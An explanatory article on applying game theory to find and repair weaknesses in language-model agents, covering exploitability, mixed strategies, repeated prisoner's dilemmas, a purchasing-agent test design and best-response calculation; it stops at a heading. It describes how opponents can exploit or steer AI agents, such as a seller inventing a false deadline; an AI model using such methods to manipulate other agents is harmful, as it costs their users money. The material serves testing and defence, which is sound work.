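# Using game theory to find weaknesses in language models and repair them

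## What a game is, and when a model's play counts as a weakness

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes also depend on what others decide. Chess, auctions, price wars and haggling over a used car are all examples. Researchers have recently applied it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text and answer a written request (the prompt) with more text. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts this research into games that test how models decide, game theory as a source of training methods, and studies of how models will affect markets and society. Finding and repairing weaknesses draws on the first two. A researcher puts a model into a game, looks for an opponent who can profit from the way it plays, and uses the results to change the model.

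This matters in practice because companies now let models act for people. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) mentions Perplexity's shopping assistant, which completes purchases, and markets in which software agents bargain on both sides. A model in that position deals with another party, who may study its habits.

### A language model as a player

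In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, what each knows when choosing, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number, such as an amount of money or a score in points.

A researcher makes a language model a player by writing the game into the prompt. Affonso's prompts contain the rules with their payoffs, the history of the rounds so far, and a request for the next choice. Neutral letters such as J and F stand for the actions, so that words like "cooperate" do not bias the answer. The letter in the model's reply counts as its action.

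A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. A language model has a strategy in a working sense, because it generates text by drawing each word or piece of a word from a probability distribution. Nobody can read this strategy directly from the model, but we can send the same prompt many times in fresh conversations and count how often the model chooses each action. Those frequencies are its strategy for that prompt.

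Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models each decision in twelve versions that differed only in the letters labeling the options and the order of the options. In one game, a player has no reason to prefer either action. Gemma 4 31B, reasoning before it answered, picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies to that game. Each action came first in half the versions, so the pooled count was exactly 50/50, even though an opponent who had seen the prompt could have predicted every move.

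Researchers can also ask the model to write down its probabilities, as in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), where the model receives a table of payoffs and returns a mixed strategy for each side. This takes less compute than sampling, but it measures the strategy the model states rather than the one it plays. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) gave five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a problem whose best answer was to reply "A" 40% of the time. All five correctly worked out the 40% but then almost never answered "A". Since an opponent faces the model's actual choices, the sampled strategy is the one to test.

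Hidden information and repetition make a strategy larger. In poker, a player sees its own cards and the bets but not the other hand, so its strategy can depend only on the information available to it. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) sets this out formally. In a repeated game, the situation includes the history of play. If two players each have two actions, each round has four possible outcomes, which makes 262,144 possible histories before round ten. Researchers sample only the histories that particular opponents bring about, and a model may play well in those and badly in others.

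### A zero-sum example: rock-paper-scissors

Let a win in rock-paper-scissors pay one point, a loss cost one point and a tie pay nothing. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game: one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose sampling shows that a model plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who knows this can work out the average return on each throw:

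- Rock beats the model's scissors (25%) and loses to its paper (25%), which averages 0.
- Paper beats its rock (50%) and loses to its scissors (25%), which averages +0.25.
- Scissors beats its paper (25%) and loses to its rock (50%), which averages −0.25.

Always playing paper is therefore the opponent's best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against the other player's strategy. If the model mixed its throws evenly, every throw would earn the opponent an average of 0, so the opponent could not exploit it. When both players mix evenly, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

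Mixing evenly also gives the model its guaranteed payoff, the most a player can be sure of earning whatever the others do. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in two-player zero-sum games, the most one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest payoff the other can hold it to. This amount is called the value of the game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is 0. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains why players should expect to earn the value over time. A player who earns less should switch to a strategy that guarantees the value, and if a player earns more, the opponent should switch.

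That supplies a yardstick that needs no guess about who the opponent will be. Exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent wins from a player than it would win from perfect play. In symbols, close to those of Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, for a strategy σ facing possible opponent strategies τ:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = \max_{\tau}\, u_{\text{opp}}(\sigma,\tau) - v_{\text{opp}}$$

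Here $u_{\text{opp}}$ is the opponent's average payoff and $v_{\text{opp}}$ is what the opponent would average if both sides played perfectly. The model that favours rock has an exploitability of 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 points a round, compared with zero for a model that plays all three moves equally often. Over a hundred rounds, the model that favours rock would lose about 25 points to an opponent who had noticed the habit.

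A player with a rock habit might lose nothing to an opponent who hasn't noticed it. Against an opponent who picks each move at random with equal probability, the habit earns an average of 0, as any strategy does. Exploitability therefore measures how much a player loses to the opponent who best exploits it, while the loss in actual use depends on which opponents the player meets.

Published figures use different scales. *Equilibrium Residuals*, for example, adds up both sides' exposure and divides by twice the range of payoffs, so two players who both favour rock as above would score 0.125 there. Small samples can also make a sound player look exploitable. A model that truly mixes evenly might show 12 rocks, 10 papers and 8 scissors in 30 throws, and an opponent who picks paper after seeing those throws would appear to win 0.13 a round because of noise. Foster guards against this by choosing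 the opponent's best response on one half of the replies and measuring its payoff on the other half.

Mixing evenly is the equilibrium in standard rock-paper-scissors only because all wins count the same. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a version with altered payoffs, where the equilibrium is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. This makes it possible to distinguish a model that responds to the payoffs from one that just spreads its choices evenly.

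### An example that is not zero-sum: the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Affonso had 25 models play ten rounds with these payoffs. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The totals below are the ten-round scores of the strategy on the left against the strategy at the top.

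| | Against always cooperate | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 |

The most a player can guarantee over the ten rounds is 10 points. Always defecting earns at least 1 point a round against any opponent, and no strategy earns more than 1 a round against a constant defector. Always cooperating guarantees none of those points, while tit-for-tat guarantees all but one, which it can lose by cooperating in the first round, before the opponent has made a move.

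In equilibrium, both players defect in all ten rounds. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the argument for any fixed number of rounds, working backwards from the last. In round ten nobody can punish a defection, and defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so both defect. Nothing done in round nine can then influence round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. Two players who follow this reasoning earn 10 points each, while two who cooperate throughout earn 30 each.

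### Departure and weakness

A model's play counts as a weakness when it earns a lower payoff than the model could have got, or when someone else can steer the model against its user's interests. Departing from equilibrium is therefore not a weakness in itself.

In a zero-sum game the two standards nearly coincide, since any strategy that can lose more than the game's value has positive exploitability. Even there, a player may depart from equilibrium on purpose to win more from a flawed opponent. Against an opponent who always throws rock, mixing evenly among the three moves earns 0 on average, while paper earns 1 every round. Li and Huang study the tradeoff between such gains and the exploitability they bring, using small poker games and conventional game-solving software, with no language model. Against one flawed opponent, a compromise between equilibrium play and the full best response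 captured 46% of the available gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability.

Outside zero-sum games, play that departs from equilibrium can still earn a high payoff, and cooperative play often does. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament with 240 classical strategies. The models matched the best of these strategies and sometimes beat them. They cooperated at first, retaliated against defection and then forgave it. Counting this play as a weakness because it departs from constant defection would penalise the models for earning more.

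Affonso's data include harder cases. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, where the rate should be zero under the backward argument and is usually 10 to 20% among human players. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Against tit-for-tat, defecting in the last round raises the total from 30 to 32, so Claude loses its user at most 2 points in that pairing by cooperating. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the payoff table includes everything the user cares about. A buyer who will need the same supplier next year might gladly give up the 2 points. Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that they may not be applying the backward argument. The frontier models played each pairing only once, so the individual percentages are rough.

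Llama 3.3 70B's play is easier to judge. It cooperated after 14.3% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 22.2% of their defections, so opponents got more cooperation from it by defecting. If the second rate held in the ten-round game above, the model would earn about 7.8 points against a constant defector, less than tit-for-tat's 9 and the guaranteed 10. Tit-for-tat gives up one point for a chance at 30, but Llama gets nothing in return for the points it loses.

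Foster's main game shows a less obvious way that departing from equilibrium can lose money. One player, Row, wins by matching the other's choice, and Column wins by mismatching. In one version with a base prize of $100, a match on the action "Top" pays Row $800, and every other outcome pays Row $100 or $200. In equilibrium Row plays Top exactly half the time, however large the prize for matching on Top, because Row's mix must leave Column indifferent between its two actions. When they reasoned first, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies, as did 96% of the people in a 2001 experiment. A Column player who expects this avoids the match, and a Row player who always plays Top then gets $100. Row could have guaranteed an average of $187.50 by playing Top one time in eight. The equilibrium mix would have averaged $150 against the same opponent, so the guaranteed payoff is a better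 measure of how much the models gave up.

Detecting steering doesn't require calculating an equilibrium. Suppose a buying agent would normally get an item for $80 but pays $90 because the seller invented a deadline. The user is $10 worse off, and we can find this loss by running the same negotiation without the false deadline.

### Who moves first

Everything so far assumed that the players choose at the same moment. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors sees the model's throw before choosing, it wins every round, however the model mixes. If the opponent sees only the model's probabilities, a model that mixes evenly still holds the opponent's average payoff to 0. Conitzer distinguishes between seeing a mixture and seeing the action drawn from it. A test that leaks the model's choice to the opponent therefore makes every model look easy to beat.

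A deployed model is close to the second case. Its developer settles its behaviour first, and then anyone with access can query it repeatedly and estimate its probabilities. Foster points out that experience against one copy could help an opponent against other copies of the same model under similar prompts. The developer also moves first when an attacker writes inputs to make a finished model misbehave.

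Moving first can also be an advantage. In Conitzer's example, player 1 chooses Up or Down and player 2 chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are (1, 1) for Up/Left, (3, 0) for Up/Right, (0, 0) for Down/Left, and (2, 1) for Down/Right. If they move simultaneously, Up is better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 plays Left and each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to Down beforehand, player 2 plays Right and player 1 gets 2. If player 1 instead commits to playing Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, Right is still better for player 2, and player 1 averages 2.49.

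Player 1's commitment to Down must be binding. If she only announces Down, she gains a point by switching to Up afterwards, and player 2, knowing this, plays Left. A model that promises in conversation to walk away above a certain price has the same problem unless its behaviour in earlier negotiations makes the promise credible. Being predictable can earn a negotiator money, although it lets opponents exploit a player in rock-paper-scissors.

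### From a weakness to a repair

Different kinds of loss call for different repairs. A model that cooperates with a constant defector needs to respond better to its opponent's moves. It can be trained on the payoffs directly or on regret, the gap between what a player earned over many rounds and what the best single fixed action would have earned. A model that gives in to a false deadline may need a rule that doesn't depend on its judgement, such as a price limit in the software around it.

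The easiest way to fix a model that is too predictable is to change its prompt or tools rather than the model itself. With the prompting method in *String Seed of Thought* (2025), a model's average score stayed near zero in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors against programs built to exploit patterns. Foster offered his six models a random-number generator. An opponent's estimated gain over its equilibrium payoff was then indistinguishable from zero against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, but remained between about 4 and 14% against the other four. Part of the reason is that the tool helps only when a model uses it. Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced, but in only 7% once one prize was larger.

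## Setting up test games and playing the model against fixed strategies

A test game is a simplified copy of a situation the model will face in use. To set one up, the researcher decides who the opponent is, what each side can do and earn, what each side sees, how many rounds they play, and how the opponent behaves. The simplest opponent is a fixed strategy, a rule written in advance that does not adapt to the model's play. Every model faces the same rule, so the results are easier to compare.

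### Five decisions, with a purchasing agent as the example

Suppose a company lets a language model order machine parts from one supplier every month for ten months.

The tester starts by listing everyone who can influence the model and what each gains from doing so. The supplier chooses what to ship and writes messages to the agent. An online marketplace may choose which offers the agent sees, and the company writes the agent's instructions. The supplier earns more if the agent keeps placing large orders after bad deliveries, so the supplier is the opponent in this test. A marketplace that earns a commission on expensive offers would need its own game, in which it chooses how to rank the offers.

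Each month the agent places a large or a small order, and the supplier ships good or cheap parts at the same price. The table gives illustrative payoffs as monthly profits, with the company's first and the supplier's second.

| | Supplier ships good parts | Supplier ships cheap parts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent places a large order | $300, $300 | −$100, $500 |
| Agent places a small order | $100, $100 | $50, $150 |

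The supplier earns more by shipping cheap parts, whatever the agent orders. The agent does best with a large order if the parts are good and a small one if they are cheap. Always placing small orders guarantees the company at least $50 a month, or $500 over ten months, and no strategy can guarantee more. If the agent always placed large orders and the supplier always shipped good parts, each side would make $3,000.

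The third decision is what each side sees. In this game the supplier makes the month's batch before the order arrives, and the agent learns the quality only after using the parts. Both sides remember all earlier months. Letting the supplier see the order first would change the game, because it could then send cheap parts only with large orders. The tester must also decide whether to tell the agent the supplier's profits. Real buyers rarely know them, so a prompt that lists them gives the agent information it usually won't have in practice.

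The number of rounds determines which habits the test can detect. A one-month game shows only whether the agent trusts a stranger, so seeing how it responds to good and bad deliveries takes a longer game, such as ten months. If both players know that month ten is the last, the backward argument from the prisoner's dilemma applies, and in equilibrium the supplier ships cheap parts every month.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma with a random ending, so a test that uses one shouldn't count cooperation as a failure to reason backwards. Singh ran games of 50 rounds and also games that had a 5% chance of ending after each round, which last 20 rounds on average. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, always cooperating earns an average of 60 points in the random-length game. Always defecting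 earns an average of 24, which is 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of an average of 19 later rounds.

Finally, the tester chooses the opponents, each of which should test a different habit. Four fixed suppliers would make a reasonable start:

- One always ships good parts, which tests whether the agent takes an available gain.
- One always ships cheap parts, which tests whether the agent protects itself.
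- One ships good parts until the last month, which tests whether the agent plans for the ending.
- One ships cheap parts in months three, six and nine, which tests how the agent treats occasional bad deliveries.

The table shows what three simple agents would earn over ten months. The copying agent starts with a large order, then orders large after a good delivery and small after a cheap one. The last row shows the most an agent could earn if it knew the supplier's plan.

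| | Always good | Always cheap | Cheap in last month | Cheap every third month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders large | $3,000 | −$1,000 | $2,600 | $1,800 |
| Copies the last delivery | $3,000 | $350 | $2,600 | $1,200 |
| Always orders small | $1,000 | $500 | $950 | $850 |
| Most possible | $3,000 | $500 | $2,750 | $2,250 |

The tester can run the language model against each supplier and compare its earnings with those in these rows. A model that loses $1,000 to the second supplier is ignoring what it receives. A model that makes $1,000 from the first supplier is too cautious, a problem that a test with only dishonest suppliers would miss.

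### Controls, and the false results they prevent

The story around a game can change how a model plays even when the payoffs stay the same. Lorè and Heydari (2023) showed this in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* by testing GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games, each a different arrangement of the same four payoffs (10, 5, 3 and 2 points).

| Game | Both cooperate | Cooperate against a defector | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
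|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Prisoner's delight | 10 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

In prisoner's delight, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does, the reverse of the prisoner's dilemma. In stag hunt a player should match the other's choice, and in snowdrift a player should do the opposite. Lorè and Heydari set each game in five stories: a diplomatic summit, a meeting of two chief executives, a decision on environmental policy, two colleagues competing for promotion, and two friends choosing a code of conduct. Each model played each of the 20 combinations of game and story 300 times, always for a single round.

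GPT-3.5 mostly defected, and the story affected its choices more than the payoffs did. In the story about colleagues, its defection rates in the four games were statistically indistinguishable. It often defected even in prisoner's delight, where defecting always earns less. GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs. In most stories it tended to cooperate in stag hunt and prisoner's delight and to defect in the other two games, but in the story about friends it cooperated in all four. A tester who used only that story would have concluded that GPT-4 cooperates whatever the incentives.

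However, the stories also changed the goal. The chief executive's task was to earn the largest profit for the firm, while the friend's was to choose what would most benefit the friendship. GPT-4 may have cooperated with the friend because it was following that instruction. A cleaner test would keep the sentence about the goal identical and change only the setting. For example, a test of the purchasing agent could present the same payoffs as orders for machine parts, for office supplies and for unnamed goods.

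Tests should also vary the language and the personality instructions. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large play in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Mandarin Chinese, with native speakers correcting the translations. Pairs of agents, each told to be cooperative or selfish, played ten-round games, and each setup ran ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more in English than in the other languages when they didn't know the number of rounds. Mistral Large varied most between languages. A company that tests its agent in English therefore can't assume that the results will hold when the agent deals with Vietnamese suppliers.

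In the same experiments, selfish agents took advantage of cooperative ones in the prisoner's dilemma. In a game where both players gain by matching their choices, the selfish instruction sharply reduced matching, so the selfish agents earned less too. These results partly measure how well a model follows instructions, so a tester should include the instructions the agent will have at work. If the company tells its agent to "be a friendly partner", the tester should run the games with and without that sentence to see how much it matters.

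The labels and order of the actions can also produce a false result. A model that prefers the letter J, or whichever option comes first, will look cooperative if the cooperative action always has that letter or position. Affonso draws one of six neutral letter pairs for each game and shuffles the order of the options every round. Lorè and Heydari called their actions C and D, the letters that textbooks use for cooperate and defect, so the models may have recognised the game from the labels. Shuffling spreads a preference for the first option evenly across the actions but doesn't remove it, as Foster's experiment with Gemma showed. Testers should therefore record the label and position of each option and check whether either predicts the model's choice.

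Too few runs leave the measured rates imprecise. If a model cooperates half the time, a sample of 30 independent runs will usually land within about 18 percentage points of the true rate, and a sample of 300 within about 6. Rounds within one game do not count as independent runs, because one early defection can change the rounds that follow. Temperature controls how much a model's answers vary. At temperature 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a test needs few runs, but it doesn't measure the mixed strategy that users encounter at ordinary settings.

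The program that runs the game also has to read a choice from each reply, and some replies contain no valid choice. If the program counts these as defections, the model looks less cooperative than it is. Affonso's program logs each failure and leaves that game out of the analysis, and fewer than 1% of replies failed. The failed replies are also worth reading. A purchasing agent that answers "I need to check with my manager" has failed to choose an order size, but that may be what the company wants.

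Limits on reply length can distort results in a similar way. Lorè and Heydari told the models to think step by step but answer with a single letter, and capped replies at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the GPT models and 8 for LLaMa-2. Their results therefore apply to models that answered with almost no written reasoning.

Finally, a model may have learned the game in training. Buscemi and colleagues rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and replaced the numerical payoffs with consequences such as starvation. The models cooperated about as often as before and, when asked, identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. Good play in a famous game may therefore come from memory. Recognition can also mislead a model, as when GPT-4 described Lorè and Heydari's stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma. One control is to change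 the payoffs until the well-known answer is wrong. Another is to ask the model, in a separate conversation, to identify the game.

### What fixed opponents have shown

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another in 144 kinds of two-player game, for ten rounds each. The models did well when pursuing their own interest was enough and badly when they had to coordinate. To see why, the researchers then had GPT-4 play against simple fixed strategies.

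When an opponent defected in the first round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the currency of the payoffs made no difference. But GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes.

Whether this grudge is a weakness depends on the opponent. Suppose GPT-4 cooperates in round one, meets a defection, and defects from then on, with the payoffs from the first section. Against Akata's opponent, who defects once and then keeps cooperating, it earns 45 points. Forgiving the opponent, by cooperating again from round three, would earn only 29. If the opponent instead plays tit-for-tat and defected in round one by accident, the grudge earns 13 points and forgiving from round three earns 26. A test with only the first opponent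 would make the grudge look better, even though it earns less than forgiving against the second.

The coordination failure is easier to judge. In the game called the battle of the sexes, two players gain only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues wrote an opponent that alternated, starting with GPT-4's favourite, but GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite anyway. Buscemi and colleagues use payoffs of 10 for matching on the preferred option and 7 for matching on the other. With those payoffs, GPT-4's approach would earn it 50 points over ten rounds, compared with 85 for taking turns.

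When asked to predict the opponent's next move, GPT-4 got the alternation right from round five, or from round three when it watched the game as an outsider. When asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round six. This change only requires a longer prompt, but it took effect too late to recover the whole loss in a ten-round game. The experiment covers one 2023 model at temperature 0, so a tester would have to check whether the change helps a newer one.

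Affonso's study, from April 2026, covers far more models and games, with 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials (complete games). The games involve cooperation, auctions, bargaining, trust, coordination and risk. Sixteen models, mostly small and cheap, played one another, themselves and the fixed strategies, with five trials per pairing. Nine frontier models, the most capable in the study, played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, a version of it that forgives one defection in ten, and one that always does the opposite of the opponent's last move.

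The models' success rates in coordination games ranged from 62% to 85%, but their cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The cooperation rates cover ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, contributing to a shared fund, and harvesting from a shared resource.

Some models' cooperation rates differ partly because they faced different opponents. In Affonso's data, the opponent had just cooperated in 72% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, which met only fixed strategies, and in 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which also met other models. Both models mostly return cooperation, so Opus had more chances to cooperate. Haiku's response rates imply that it would have cooperated about 51% of the time after the first round if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, compared with about 37% against the opponents it actually met.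 Opus's own cooperation explains some of the difference in how often their opponents cooperated, since strategies like tit-for-tat return cooperation. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate is less likely to be a result of its opponents, because it cooperated about 2% of the time or less whatever its opponent had just done.

Affonso's paper also gives inconsistent trial counts without explaining why. It reports 54,560 trials for the sixteen smaller models alone, which is more than its stated total for the whole study. The large differences between models would probably remain after a correction, but the small ones are less reliable.

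The cooperative models differed in the last round. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often as Opus 4.6, in 56 to 59% of games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, like Gemini 3 Pro, never did. GPT-4.1 fell from 47.1% in round nine to 1.5% in round ten, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60.9% to 32.2%. These percentages pool several games, including a shared-resource game in which even selfish players should hold back to prevent a collapse, so the backward argument doesn't predict zero cooperation in every game.

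In Singh's tournament, which ran each pairing 20 times, the models matched the best of 240 classical strategies. Singh also had some opponents change strategy mid-game, as a supplier might under new management. The models took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust, compared with 5.4 for human players.

That comparison is weak evidence. Only ten people took part, the paper doesn't name the models, and it says that models adapt faster than humans in one place and slower in another. The listed payoffs also don't match the cooperation rates. Models that cooperated 81.4% of the time have a listed payoff of 4.25, but under the game's stated payoffs, a player who cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 a round, even against someone who always cooperates. Changing the opponent partway through is still a useful test to copy.

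### Reading a profile

The results against fixed strategies form a profile of the model. Three measures in this profile show most directly what an opponent could gain: how often the model cooperates right after its opponent cooperated (the reciprocation rate), how often it cooperates right after its opponent defected (the forgiveness rate), and how often it cooperates in the last round.

The first two rates allow a rough estimate of what different opponents would earn. Let *r* be the reciprocation rate and *f* the forgiveness rate, and suppose the model's choice depends only on the opponent's previous move. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent's average per round, leaving out the opening move, is:

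- 3*r* if it always cooperates, because it earns 3 points whenever the model cooperates too.
- 1 + 4*f* if it always defects, because it earns 5 points when the model forgives and 1 when it doesn't.
- (1 + 4*r* + 3*f*) / 2 if it alternates between cooperating and defecting.

The table applies these formulas to five of Affonso's models.

| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent always defects | Opponent alternates |
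|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 | 2.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.56 |

An opponent of Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash does best by cooperating, which is good for the user too. An opponent of GPT-4o Mini earns slightly more by defecting every second round, because the model often responds to the cooperative rounds by cooperating. An opponent of DeepSeek R1 does best by always defecting. The model would then earn about 0.77 points a round, less than the 1 point it could guarantee by always defecting.

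GPT-5 Nano loses almost nothing to a player that always defects, but it also gives other players no reason to cooperate. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would place small orders with every supplier, which is safe but gives up most of the profit a good supplier could bring.

A very low forgiveness rate causes a different problem. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after only 0.3% of defections. If an agent like that received one bad batch by accident and never trusted the supplier again, the company would make $100 a month from good parts when it could make $300. But a high forgiveness rate lets the supplier send cheap parts more often. The right rate depends on how often honest suppliers make mistakes, which a company can estimate from its own deliveries.

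The last-round rate shows how easily an opponent can exploit the model at the end of the game. If the agent always places a large order in month ten, the supplier can ship cheap parts and make $500, compared with $300 for good ones. The company then loses $100, whereas a small order would have earned it $50. A model that never cooperates in the last round avoids this loss, but a supplier who expects this has less reason to ship good parts in month nine.

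These estimates are only a guide to which opponents to try next, because Affonso's rates pool ten games and many opponents, and a model may respond to more than the previous move. If the formulas suggest that alternating would score well, the tester can write an alternating opponent and measure its score.

A model's behavior in one kind of game may also not predict its behavior in another. Affonso's models demanded between 32% and 51% of the total when bargaining, and those that cooperated more in the cooperation games did not demand less. A company whose agent will bargain over prices needs to test it in a bargaining game.

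### A new model version needs a new profile

Cooperation rates changed a great deal between versions of the same product, rising from 23.0% in GPT-5.3 to 48.4% in GPT-5.4 and falling from 56.2% in Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four models belong to the frontier group, which faced only fixed strategies, so a different mix of opponents doesn't easily explain these changes. Each rate comes from 56 to 90 games, which is enough to detect differences of this size.

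Affonso gives the example of a company that replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini in a purchasing agent. Cooperation would drop from 50.3% to 6.3%. At those rates, defections would nearly double, from about 50% to 94% of moves, although Affonso says the new model would defect 33 times more often. The change could still ruin a relationship with a supplier, and the company would not have seen it coming from an ordinary test of the model's abilities.

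Developers release new models faster than researchers publish profiles of them. Foster's experiments already include GPT-6 Luna, a generation later than any OpenAI model in Affonso's study. A company should therefore keep its test games and run them again whenever the model, the instructions or the settings change. It should also record the exact model version. Buscemi and colleagues ran Mistral's model under the name "mistral-large-latest", which points to whatever version is newest, so anyone who repeats the experiment later may test a different model.

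Repeating the tests is fairly cheap. Affonso's whole study cost $1,950, and a trial with Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model, cost about 15 cents. At that price, 300 trials against each of the four suppliers above would cost about $180.

### What fixed opponents miss

A set of fixed strategies may not include the best response to the model's play, so the highest payoff among them is, apart from sampling noise, a lower bound on what a well-informed opponent could win. For example, a ten-round game with two actions has 1,024 possible sequences of opponent moves, and 13 strategies that each play once can produce at most 13 of them.

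A fixed strategy also doesn't change to exploit the model's mistakes. Against the supplier who ships cheap parts every third month, the agent that always orders large makes $1,800 and the copying agent makes $1,200, so this test favours the agent that ignores bad deliveries. A real supplier could notice that the orders never shrink and start shipping cheap parts every month. The supplier would then make $5,000, and the company would lose $1,000. No supplier can make more than $3,200 from the copying agent over the ten months, which is only $200 more than it would make by shipping good parts throughout.

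Adding a supplier who always ships cheap parts would have exposed this habit. But the tester has to think of each opponent in advance, and every strategy on the list could miss a habit that depends on an unusual sequence of deliveries. Finding such a habit requires an opponent that learns from the agent's choices.

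## Training an opponent to exploit the model

To find out how much a supplier could take from a purchasing agent, a tester needs to find the supplier's best response to that agent. In a small game, the tester can calculate it. In a larger game, the tester can train an opponent by trial and error, either against the model itself or against an imitation that takes less compute to run.

### Calculating the best response

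The copying agent from the last section orders large after good parts and small after cheap ones. We can find the supplier's best plan against it by working backwards from month ten. In the last month, the supplier earns more from cheap parts whatever the agent orders, making $500 on a large order and $150 on a small one. In month nine, if the order is large, the supplier can earn $300 by shipping good parts and then $500 in month ten, or $500 by shipping cheap parts and then $150. Good parts earn more in total, $800 rather than $650. Repeating the comparison back to month one gives the $3,200 maximum from the last section, which the supplier earns by shipping good parts for nine months and cheap parts in the tenth.

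This is quick because the copying agent's order depends only on the last delivery. A language model's order can depend on everything that has happened, and over ten months there are 349,525 histories at which it might have to choose. Sampling 100 replies at each one would cost about $520,000 at the roughly 1.5 cents a reply that Affonso paid for Claude Opus 4.6. At temperature 0, replies barely vary, so only the supplier's choices create new histories. The tester then needs just 1,023 replies, which would cost about $15, but the result may not hold at the temperature customers use.

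Hidden information, as in poker, complicates the calculation, because the opponent has to act the same way in situations it can't tell apart. The sequence form is a way of writing down a game that deals with this. It lists every sequence of actions a player could take, along with what the player sees on the way, and gives each sequence a weight, which is the probability that the player's own choices produce it. If a player checks half the time and then calls a bet a third of the time, the sequence "check, call" has a weight of 1/6. The opponent's average payoff is a simple weighted sum of these numbers, so a linear program (a standard method for maximising such sums under constraints) can find the best response:

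$$\max_{x}\; x^{\top} A\, y \quad \text{subject to} \quad E x = e,\;\; x \ge 0$$

Here $x$ lists the opponent's weights and $y$ lists the model's, which the tester has estimated by sampling. $A$ contains the opponent's payoff for each pair of sequences, multiplied by the probability of the cards or other chance events that lead there. The condition $Ex = e$ makes the weights of the actions at each decision add up to the weight of the sequence that led to it. A second linear program, in which both players choose their weights, gives the value of the game. The exploitability is the best response's payoff minus that value.

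The program grows in proportion to the size of the game, so it is still impractical for large games. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, as barely feasible. The no-limit version has about 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. A negotiation in ordinary language has no fixed list of moves, so a tester would first have to sort the messages into a few types, such as offering a discount or setting a deadline.

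### Training against the frozen model

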